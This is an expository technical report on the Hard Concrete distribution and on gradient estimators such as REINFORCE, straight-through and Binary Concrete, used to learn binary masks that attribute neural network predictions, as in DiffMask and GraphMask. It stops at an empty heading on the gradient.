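# Learning stochastic binary masks with the Hard Concrete distribution to attribute model predictions

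## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

The Hard Concrete distribution is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 in which a draw has a nonzero chance of being exactly 0. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced it in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* for pruning, which means switching off weights that a neural network can do without. Researchers later used it to find which parts of an input a trained model needs for a given prediction. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, described DiffMask, which removes a language model's input words and internal states. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, described GraphMask, which removes connections in neural networks that run on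 graphs.

### Attribution and erasure

Attribution means giving each input or internal part of a model a score for its role in a prediction. Suppose a sentiment classifier, a network that labels text as positive or negative, gives the sentence "The film is brilliant and moving" a 0.98 probability of being positive (the figures for this sentence are illustrative). An attribution should show how much "brilliant" and "film" each contributed to that prediction.

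Erasure tests how much something matters to a prediction by removing it, running the classifier again and comparing the results. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed this as a general method for language processing and applied it to words, hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors. It scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is removed. Some scores were negative because removing the word improved the prediction, as with "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

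The simplest version removes one word at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word $x_i$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the predicted label and $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without that word. Now suppose the example sentence still scores 0.95 without "brilliant" and 0.96 without "moving", but 0.52 without both. Each adjective gets an importance of 0.03 or less, because each covers for the other. De Cao and colleagues cite this effect, known as saturation, as a reason to distrust one-at-a-time removal. The obvious repair is to remove sets of words.

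Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts whose removal changes the label. DiffMask and GraphMask instead look for the largest set that can be removed without changing the prediction, so they treat a part as irrelevant if the prediction stays the same without it.

Feng and colleagues had already tested how much of an input can be removed without changing the prediction. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On that dataset, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. Human readers scored 80.58 on the original questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones (in F1, a measure of overlap with the right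 answer). It's hard to believe the model used only "did" when it had the full question. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for this problem, in which a word can be removed without changing a known prediction even though the model used it.

Erasure guarantees only that no information from the removed words reaches the output in the second run. If the output stays the same, the remaining words were therefore enough to produce it. Gradient and attention scores don't guarantee even this.

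A gradient score multiplies a word's vector by the slope of the output with respect to that vector. Computing all $n$ scores takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs $n$ forward passes. Feng and colleagues report that both methods picked the same words for removal in their experiments. But the slope only describes the effect of a tiny change to the word's vector, so removing the word can change the output a lot even when the slope is zero.

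Attention weights, which many networks compute to average over their inputs, look more promising because they are part of the computation itself. They may well be useful as a noisy indicator of importance, but a low weight does not guarantee that the network ignored a word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative film review on which the classifier's attention favoured the word "waste" and constructed different weights that favoured "was". The output was 0.01 with both sets of weights. Across their datasets, attention in recurrent networks correlated only modestly with leave-one-out importance, at about 0.3 on a large set of film reviews. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe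 and Pinter replied that such results do not disprove the usefulness of attention as explanation, and the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Write the input as a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one per token (a word or piece of a word). Attach to each a gate $z_i$, a number that is 1 if the token stays and 0 if it goes. The list of all gates, $z$, is the mask. The masked input is

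$$\hat{x}_i = z_i \cdot x_i + (1 - z_i) \cdot b,$$

so that a gate of 1 passes the token through unchanged and a gate of 0 puts some fixed vector $b$ in its place. Erasure then becomes

$$\min_{z \in \{0,1\}^n} \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big] \le m .$$

Here $\|z\|_0$, the $L_0$ "norm", is the number of nonzero gates. The divergence $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $m$ is the largest divergence allowed.

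For the film sentence, the mask that keeps only "brilliant" and the mask that keeps only "moving" might both satisfy the constraint with an objective value of 1. They would then be equally good solutions to the problem as written.

The $L_0$ penalty is the same for every non-zero value, whatever its size. Louizos and colleagues contrast it with the $L_1$ norm, which sums absolute values. Shrinking a value from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the $L_1$ norm but leaves $L_0$ unchanged, because $L_0$ falls only when a value becomes exactly 0.

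### What to put in the place of a removed word

The results depend heavily on the choice of the vector $b$. Deleting the word instead has side effects. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes ungrammatical without "is". A common alternative is to set $b$ to zero, but De Cao and colleagues object that this assumes the zero vector carries no information. Zero is a point in the space of word vectors like any other, and a network will still produce some output for it even if it never appeared in training.

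There is evidence that this makes explanations worse. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) compared zero replacement with averaging the prediction over possible substitute words. Zero replacement often failed to explain the prediction at all, and it gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose we train a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and explain its predictions by swapping each word for a placeholder token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never occurred in the training data, that output depends largely on things like the random starting weights, so the explanations partly reflect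 them too.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly an image classifier's output fell as they overwrote the pixels each method rated highest. The ranking changed with the replacement value. They also proved that the replacement matters even for a linear model, where replacing inputs with zero makes one group of methods optimal and adding uniform noise makes a different group optimal. They argue that a good replacement removes information without producing inputs that are unusual for the model, and that it should therefore depend on the model but not on the individual image.

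DiffMask and GraphMask learn $b$ together with the gates while keeping the explained model fixed. (The papers call $b$ a baseline, but this report uses "replacement vector" because "baseline" also has another meaning.) They learn one vector for the whole training set, or one per layer when masking internal states, so $b$ depends on the model and not on the individual input, much as Picard and colleagues recommend. GraphMask has another reason to use a replacement vector, which is that a graph network sums or averages the messages arriving along edges and can become unstable if many edges vanish. Replacing a message with a neutral one keeps the number of messages the same.

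Direct evidence for learning the replacement vector $b$ is limited. When De Cao and colleagues ran DiffMask on single examples, with no shared training across the dataset, it removed every hidden state at every layer because it had learned a $b$ tailored to that one example. When they also stopped learning $b$, the method found no meaningful pattern. They report no run that keeps the shared training and drops only the learned vector, so its separate contribution remains unmeasured. Learning $b$ also doesn't fully answer the objection from Hase and colleagues, since the model being explained wasn't trained with that vector either. They instead train the model on inputs with most tokens removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and doesn't help when the model to be explained already exists.

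### Why neither search nor ordinary gradients will do

A sentence of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible masks, so the six-word film sentence has 64. A sentence of 25 tokens has 33,554,432, and trying them all at a thousand runs of the model per second would take a little over nine hours. At 40 tokens it would take about 35 years. De Cao and colleagues computed exact solutions to check their method, but only for sentences of up to 25 words, about 54% of their data. Approximate searches take less computation, but they still need many runs of the model for every sentence they explain.

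The usual way to avoid searching a huge space in machine learning is gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes when each parameter moves slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. One could try to use it to train a small gating network that takes the model's internal states as input and outputs a gate for each token. But the gradient is useless here, as the case of a single gate shows.

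To output exactly 0 or 1, the gating network has to pass its raw score through a step function, such as one that returns 1 if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the score moves from 2.0 to 1.9, the gate stays at 1, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. The $L_0$ count has the same problem even if the gate can take values in between, because a token adds 1 to the count whether $z_i$ is 0.5 or 0.4, and adds nothing only when $z_i$ reaches 0. Gradient descent multiplies these derivatives together, gets zero, and leaves the parameters unchanged.

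### Making the gates random

The way out is to stop asking the gating network for a decision and ask it for a probability. Let gate $i$ be a coin flip that comes up 1 with keep probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise, and minimise the loss on average over the flips. Louizos and colleagues set up pruning in this way, and the two 2020 methods take it over. The expected number of kept tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|_0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i ,$$

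which has a slope of 1 in every $\pi_i$. The expected divergence is an average over all masks, each weighted by its probability, and this too changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

The slope of the expected loss now depends on how much a word affects the output. Suppose a single gate keeps a word with probability $\pi$. Keeping the word adds 1 to the $L_0$ penalty and leaves the output unchanged, while removing it adds no penalty but changes the output by a divergence of 2. If the two terms have equal weight, the expected loss is $\pi + 2(1 - \pi) = 2 - \pi$. Its slope is $-1$, so gradient descent raises $\pi$. If removing the word changes the output by only 0.1, the expected loss is $\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.1 + 0.9\pi$. Its slope is $0.9$, so descent lowers $\pi$.

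Averaging the loss over masks also leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged, at least when the constraint is a weighted term in the loss, as in this example. The average can't be lower than the loss of the best single mask, and it equals that loss when the probabilities are set to 0 or 1 so that this mask is always chosen.

The exact average runs over all $2^n$ masks, so in practice we estimate it from a few masks drawn at random. But each entry of a sampled mask is either 0 or 1, so we can't differentiate it with respect to $\pi_i$. REINFORCE, an older estimator, gets a gradient without differentiating through the sample, but that gradient is very noisy. The alternative is to replace each binary entry with a continuous random variable that behaves almost like a binary one.

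### Why a gate of 0.01 is not a closed gate

A continuous variable can come very close to 0 without reaching it. At $z_i = 0.01$, the masked token is $\hat{x}_i = 0.01\,x_i + 0.99\,b$. Since $b$ is a known constant, subtracting $0.99\,b$ and multiplying by 100 recovers $x_i$. A network can do something similar. If $b$ is zero, a layer that rescales its input to a standard size, as layers in transformers routinely do, will turn $0.01\,x_i$ back into practically the same vector as $x_i$. At $z_i = 0$, the masked token is $b$ and contains no information about $x_i$. De Cao and colleagues note in a footnote that only a true 0 is guaranteed to mask an input completely, and that any other value may leak information.

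Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied a system for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The system already has soft gates on the messages between words, and these gates averaged 0.16. Dropping every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below that average removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%, so the system had been relying on weakly gated messages. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the messages in each of two versions of the system and lowered F1 by less than 1%. Some of that difference may come from the learned replacement vector, but the size of a soft gate was clearly a poor indicator of whether the system needed a message.

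Louizos and colleagues wanted exact zeros, since a weight of exactly zero needs no computation. They therefore rejected the Binary Concrete distribution, the existing continuous approximation of a coin flip, because its values lie strictly between 0 and 1. Both pruning and attribution need a gate that is sometimes exactly 0 but still responds smoothly to its parameters.

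## 1992 to 2016: estimating gradients through random yes-or-no choices

To train random gates, we must estimate the gradient of the expected loss from a few sampled masks. By 2016 researchers had several ways to do this, each with a defect that matters for attribution.

### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that produce random outputs and receive a numerical reward for them. Some units in these networks output 1 with a certain probability and 0 otherwise, as a random gate does. His learning rule, which he named REINFORCE, requires the value of the reward but not its gradient.

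Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the probability of drawing mask $z$ when the gating network has parameters $\theta$, and let $f(z)$ be the loss that this mask produces. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \sum_z f(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z).$$

We can't estimate this sum by drawing masks, because the terms $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z)$ are not probabilities. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, which means that $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Substituting this gives

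$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\, f(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big],$$

which is an average over masks again. To estimate it, draw a mask, run the model to get the loss, and multiply the loss by the gradient of the mask's log-probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. As Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution*, $f$ doesn't have to be differentiable or even continuous. The gates can therefore be exactly 0 or 1, and the $L_0$ count can go straight into the loss.

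The gradient estimate is noisy even with one gate. Let the gate $z$ be open ($z = 1$) with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where the logit $a$ can be any real number. The derivative of the log-probability of $z$ with respect to $a$ is $z - \pi$. Suppose $\pi = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.8 if the gate is open and 1.0 if it is closed. The expected loss is $1 - 0.2\pi$, and $\pi$ changes with $a$ at the rate $\pi(1-\pi) = 0.25$, so the true gradient is $-0.2 \times 0.25 = -0.05$. Gradient descent should therefore raise $a$ slightly, making the gate more likely to open.

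A single draw gives something very different:

- If the gate comes up open, the estimate is $0.8 \times (1 - 0.5) = +0.4$.
- If it comes up closed, the estimate is $1.0 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.5$.

These estimates average to $-0.05$, but each is at least eight times too large in magnitude, and half the time the sign is wrong. Their standard deviation is 0.45, so it takes 81 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

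This happens because both losses are positive. Each draw makes the sampled choice less likely, even if it was the better one, and all the learning comes from the small difference in size between the two updates. Williams describes the opposite problem when all rewards are positive: each draw makes the sampled choice more likely, and the unit can get stuck on the worse output. He reports that REINFORCE is "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

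### Reward baselines

The standard remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the reward baseline, from the loss before multiplying. (It has nothing to do with the replacement vector of the same name.) Subtracting it doesn't change the average, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big] = b \sum_z \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

With $b = 0.9$, an open gate gives $(0.8 - 0.9) \times 0.5 = -0.05$ and a closed gate gives $(1.0 - 0.9) \times (-0.5) = -0.05$, so every draw now gives the exact gradient. Williams noted that any $b$ between the two losses gives estimates with the correct sign. For example, with $b = 0.85$ the two estimates are $-0.025$ and $-0.075$.

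Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, give the value of $b$ that minimises the variance:

$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\pi)^2 f(z)]}{\mathbb{E}[(z-\pi)^2]}.$$

For a single gate, the best baseline is $(1-\pi) f(1) + \pi f(0)$. At $\pi = 0.5$ it equals the average loss, 0.9. At $\pi = 0.9$ it is 0.98, while the average loss is 0.82, so the two generally differ.

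A constant baseline works perfectly here only because there is a single gate, so the loss takes just two values and one constant can balance them. With more gates, the loss also changes when any other gate flips, and no constant can cancel that. Computing $b = 0.9$ also requires both losses, and anyone who has both can compute the gradient directly. In practice, people use a running average of recent losses as the baseline, or train a small network to predict the loss for each input. Williams found that adaptive baselines can speed up learning greatly. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) still describes REINFORCE as widely applicable but prone to high variance.

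### Selecting words with REINFORCE

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used this estimator to train a network that picks out the words behind a prediction. The main task was to predict a beer review's star ratings for appearance, smell and palate from its text. One network, the generator, reads the whole review and assigns each word a probability of selection. A second network, the encoder, receives only the selected words and predicts the rating. The training data contain ratings but no information about which words matter.

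For a predicted rating $\tilde{y}$ and a true rating $y$, the cost of a sampled selection is

$$(\tilde{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| .$$

The $\lambda_1$ term is a sparsity penalty on the number of selected words. The $\lambda_2$ term is a continuity penalty on the number of switches between selected and unselected words, so phrases are penalised less than scattered words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review then add a penalty of $7\lambda_1$, whereas three scattered words add $15\lambda_1$. The encoder learns by ordinary backpropagation, because the training objective is a smooth function of its weights. The generator affects the objective only through the sampled selection, so it learns by REINFORCE.

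Ratings for aspects of a beer correlate strongly (63.5% on average), so a model could predict the smell rating from remarks about taste. The researchers therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with weaker correlations. They tested the selections on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence describes. The table gives the percentage of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect, with each method selecting about the same number of words.

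| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, words selected independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator selected 13% to 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

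A second test, on finding similar questions in a technical support forum, had less impressive results. Searching with the full body of a question gave a mean average precision of 53.0 (higher is better). The best of four generator runs scored 55.6 using 32.8% of the words, and another scored 54.6 using 11.6%. But the weakest run scored 52.6, and searching with the question's title alone scored 60.0.

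So REINFORCE can learn good masks over text, although both versions of the generator made poor selections in the early passes through the data and improved only after some trial and error. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction as a possible addition. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) agrees that the method works well but warns of high variance, because there are so many possible selections to explore.

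The beer experiment is also an easier problem than explaining an existing model, because its encoder trains together with the generator and can adapt to inputs of only a few words. The model that DiffMask explains stays fixed.

### The straight-through estimator

Bengio and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which they called the straight-through estimator and credited to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the forward pass, the gate is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, we treat the step function as the identity, so its derivative is 1 instead of 0. The method is very easy to program.

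The estimate for the logit $a$ is then $f'(z)$, the slope of the loss at the sampled gate value. A common variant multiplies this by $\pi(1-\pi)$, the rate at which $\pi$ changes with $a$. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) complains that the literature uses "straight-through" both for the crude identity rule and for an estimator derived from a linear approximation. The variant with $\pi(1-\pi)$ is easier to compare with the truth, since the two formulas are

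$$\text{true gradient: } \pi(1-\pi)\,\big[f(1) - f(0)\big], \qquad \text{straight-through: } \pi(1-\pi)\, f'(z).$$

The straight-through estimator replaces the difference in loss between an open and a closed gate with the slope of the loss at the sampled value. The two are equal if the loss is a straight line between open and closed. With $f(z) = 1 - 0.2z$, which matches the earlier gate, every draw gives a gradient estimate of exactly $-0.05$.

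Now bend the line without moving its ends, for example with

$$f(z) = 1 + 0.3z - 1.5z^2 + z^3 .$$

The loss is still 1.0 for a closed gate and 0.8 for an open one, so the true gradient is still $-0.05$. But the curve has a slope of $+0.3$ at both $z = 0$ and $z = 1$, and falls only in between. Every draw therefore gives a gradient estimate of $+0.075$, and gradient descent closes a gate that it should open. Drawing more masks doesn't correct this error, because the estimate is the same for every draw.

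Bengio and colleagues say the estimator is "clearly" biased but has the right sign when there is only one layer of random units. The curve above is a counterexample, so their statement must require some condition on the loss. Williams had already observed in 1992 that, for a nonlinear function of a binary unit's output, the average slope need have no particular relationship to the slope of the average. In attribution, $f$ includes everything the model computes after the gate, and there's no reason to expect a deep network's output to change linearly as a word fades out.

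The straight-through estimator often works despite its bias. Bengio and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 2,000 gates, each open about 10% of the time. The test error was 1.39% with straight-through and 1.89% with the unbiased estimator. The unbiased estimator also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gating network than for the rest of the model. *MuProp* (2015) also reports that straight-through performs well in practice, but its own unbiased estimator did significantly better on certain tasks.

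Later results are just as mixed. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) found that one popular variant of the straight-through estimator, whose backward slope doesn't match the noise in the forward pass, estimates the gradient much less accurately. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), accuracy stayed below about 93% with the identity rule in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with a different estimator there. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), however, found straight-through gradients effective in its applications. The straight-through estimator seems to be a useful heuristic, but it can fail without any visible sign.

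### Reparameterisation

We can differentiate through a random draw more cleanly if the draw is continuous. For example, we can write a normally distributed variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as $y = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal draw that doesn't depend on either parameter. Once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, $y$ is an ordinary function with slope 1 in $\mu$ and slope $\varepsilon$ in $\sigma$, so backpropagation works as usual.

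Williams described this method for normal variables in 1992. According to Maddison and colleagues, three groups independently introduced it in 2014 for training probabilistic models, under its now usual name, reparameterisation. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting estimators pathwise. They tend to have low variance because they use more information than REINFORCE. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for each gate, whereas REINFORCE gives every gate the same number, the total loss, and needs many random samples to separate the gates' effects.

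We can write a coin flip in this form too. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and open the gate if

$$\log u - \log(1-u) + a > 0 .$$

This happens when $u > 1 - \pi$, which has the required probability $\pi$. All the randomness is now in $u$, but the last step is still a yes-or-no comparison with a derivative of zero.

### Binary Concrete

In 2016, Maddison and colleagues and, independently, Jang, Gu and Poole, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), replaced the comparison with a smooth function. Both papers deal with choices among any number of options. For two options the result is the Binary Concrete distribution, which has the sampling formula

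$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + a}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The location $a$ shifts the samples towards 0 or 1, and the positive temperature $\tau$ controls how closely they cluster near 0 and 1. (Maddison and colleagues write $\log\alpha$ for $a$ and $\lambda$ for $\tau$.) The sample $s$ now has a usable slope, $ds/da = s(1-s)/\tau$. Rounding $s$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives back the original coin flip, because $s$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $\pi$ at any temperature.

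On the curved loss where the straight-through estimator failed, with $a = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, the single-draw gradients $f'(s)\, s(1-s)/\tau$ average $-0.05$, which exactly matches the true gradient. Their standard deviation is about 0.044, a tenth of REINFORCE's without a baseline. Because the samples fall throughout the range between 0 and 1, the gradients reflect the drop in the middle of the curve. The exact match is a coincidence of this curve and temperature. At $\tau = 0.5$, the average is about $-0.052$.

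The next table shows what the temperature does when $a = 0$. The middle columns follow a single draw, $u = 0.3$.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Gate value $s$ | Slope $ds/da$ | Share of all draws between 0.05 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 15% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the gate behaves almost like a yes-or-no choice, but most draws have a slope close to zero. The gradient comes mainly from the few draws that land near the middle, where the slope can reach 2.5, so the estimates become noisy again. Higher temperatures give steadier gradients, but the gate behaves less like a yes-or-no choice. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, though never to zero. Maddison and colleagues keep it fixed and suggest starting the search for a good value at around 2/3.

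They also warn against setting the temperature too high. The distribution can have a peak strictly between 0 and 1 only at temperatures above 1. Training may then settle on half-open gates that work well until they are rounded. In their image experiments, the rounded network did worse than the continuous one when the temperature was too high.

Jang and colleagues compared the relaxation with the older estimators on two image tasks with binary variables: predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, and generating whole digits. The scores below are losses, so lower is better.

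| Estimator | Completing digits | Generating digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| Straight-through | 58.9 | 116.0 |
| Binary relaxation | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Binary relaxation, rounded in the forward pass | 59.3 | 111.5 |

The relaxation has the lowest loss in both columns, although it barely beats straight-through on the first task. Maddison and colleagues compared it with stronger methods, two versions of REINFORCE with well-designed baselines, and found that neither approach was consistently better. When learning to generate images, the relaxation generally did better in networks with nonlinear layers and worse in networks with linear ones. With two linear layers and one sample per image, for example, its test loss on digits was 102.1, against 92.9 for REINFORCE. A good baseline can apparently make up much of the difference between REINFORCE and the relaxation, so the case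 for the relaxation rests partly on convenience, since it works with ordinary backpropagation and needs no baseline.

### What was still missing

A more basic problem for attribution is that Binary Concrete samples never reach 0. Since $u$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the sigmoid's input is always finite, so its output is always greater than 0. Lowering the temperature only brings the samples closer to 0. (A computer may round a tiny sample to 0, but then the computed slope $s(1-s)/\tau$ is also 0.) Every sampled mask over $n$ tokens therefore has an $L_0$ of exactly $n$, so a penalty on that count is the same for every mask. The explained model also never runs with a token fully removed, and a gate of 0.0002 may still let the token's information through.

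Rounding the samples in the forward pass, as in the last row of the table above, produces exact zeros. But the model then computes the rounded function while the gradient is that of the smooth one, which is the same mismatch as in the straight-through estimator. Maddison and colleagues point out that gradients from their relaxation are biased for the original yes-or-no problem but unbiased for the continuous one, whereas nobody had shown that straight-through gradients are the gradients of any loss.

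REINFORCE has high variance, the straight-through estimator does not give the true gradient of the function that the network computes, and Binary Concrete does not produce exact zeros. The lack of zeros turned out to be the easiest of these problems to fix, by stretching the distribution slightly past 0 and setting any sample that falls below 0 to exactly 0.

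## 2017: the Hard Concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues wanted to prune a network while training it. They wrote each weight as an ordinary weight times a gate, $\theta_j = \tilde{\theta}_j z_j$, and penalised the expected number of non-zero gates. To let the gates reach exactly 0, they added two steps to Binary Concrete sampling.

### Stretching and clipping

To sample a gate, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

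$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + a}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s\,(r - l) + l, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})).$$

The first formula gives the Binary Concrete sample $s$, with location $a$ and temperature $\tau$. The second stretches it from the interval $(0, 1)$ to $(l, r)$, where $l$ is below 0 and $r$ is above 1. The third clips the result, setting values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. With $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, the gate is 0 whenever $s$ is below 1/12 and 1 whenever $s$ is above 11/12. Louizos and colleagues write $\log\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ for $a$, $\tau$, $l$ and $r$.

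Take a gate that is mostly closed, with $a = -2$, $\tau = 0.5$ and the same limits. Four draws give the following values.

| Draw $u$ | Binary Concrete $s$ | Stretched $\bar{s}$ | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.078 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.994 | 1.093 | 1 |

This gate is exactly 0 in about 69% of draws, exactly 1 in about 4%, and between 0 and 1 in the other 27%. At $a = 0$ the distribution is symmetric, with about 23% of draws at exactly 0 and about 23% at exactly 1.

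Louizos and colleagues cite earlier work that clipped normal and logistic variables to get exact zeros. They object that such variables have a single peak and so can't approximate a binary variable. I think this objection mostly fails when the variable is clipped at both ends.

A normal variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 5 falls below 0 about 46% of the time and above 1 another 46%, so clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 gives nearly a coin flip. Louizos and colleagues note that other distributions would behave similarly, as long as one can compute the probability of landing below 0 or above 1. They chose the Binary Concrete mainly because it becomes a coin flip as the temperature goes to 0.

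### The keep probability

The keep probability is the chance that a sampled gate is not exactly zero, and it has a simple formula. The gate is non-zero when $s(r-l) + l > 0$, which means

$$s > \frac{-l}{r-l}.$$

Now take the log-odds, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, of both sides. This function increases with $x$, so the inequality keeps its direction. It also undoes the sigmoid on the left. On the right, one minus the threshold is $r/(r-l)$, so the odds are $-l/r$. The condition becomes

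$$\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + a}{\tau} > \log\frac{-l}{r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u > \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\tau\log\frac{-l}{r} - a\right).$$

A uniform draw exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $1 - t$, and $1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-x)$. Therefore

$$P(z \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(a - \tau\log\frac{-l}{r}\right).$$

For the gate with $a = -2$, $\log(0.1/1.1)$ is about $-2.40$, so the keep probability is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-2 + 1.20) = 0.31$. The gate opens when $u$ exceeds 0.69, so the draw $u = 0.7$ in the table only just opened it.

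A coin flip with the same $a$ would come up 1 12% of the time. The Hard Concrete gate is non-zero more often because many draws leave it slightly open, but its expected value, $\mathbb{E}[z]$, is only about 0.13. Anyone who reports a score for a trained gate has to choose between the probability that it is non-zero, its expected value, and a third value that leaves out the noise.

Adding up the keep probabilities gives the expected $L_0$:

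$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|_0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(a_i - \tau\log\frac{-l}{r}\right).$$

This is exact and needs no random draws. If $P$ is the keep probability of a gate, the slope of the sum with respect to that gate's $a$ is $P(1-P)$, or 0.21 for the example. Only the divergence requires sampling, because it depends on what the explained model computes from each mask.

De Cao et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. both write in their appendices that one can estimate the gradient of the $L_0$ term by sampling. Differentiating through the samples can't provide this estimate, because the $L_0$ count of a sampled mask has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The formula avoids this problem by averaging over the noise before differentiating.

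### A reversed formula in the 2020 papers

Anyone implementing the method from the DiffMask or GraphMask paper should watch for an error in the sampling formula. Both papers print the stretch as

$$\bar{s} = s\,(l - r) + r$$

instead of $s(r - l) + l$. This swaps open and closed. When $s$ is near 0, the printed version gives a value near $r$, so the gate is 1. When $s$ is near 1, it gives a value near $l$, so the gate is 0. Under the printed formula, the gate with $a = -2$ would be non-zero 96% of the time instead of 31%.

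The formula contradicts the text around it, which says in both papers that a positive location moves the samples towards 1. It also contradicts how De Cao and colleagues begin training, with a bias of 5 so that the gates start with a high probability of staying open. With their values of $\tau$, $l$ and $r$, a location of 5 gives a keep probability of 99.5% under the 2017 formula, but less than 1% under the printed one.

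The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, because other sources match the 2017 version. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) restates that version, and Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, implements it. PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph networks, also implements it in its version of GraphMask (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*).

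### The gradient

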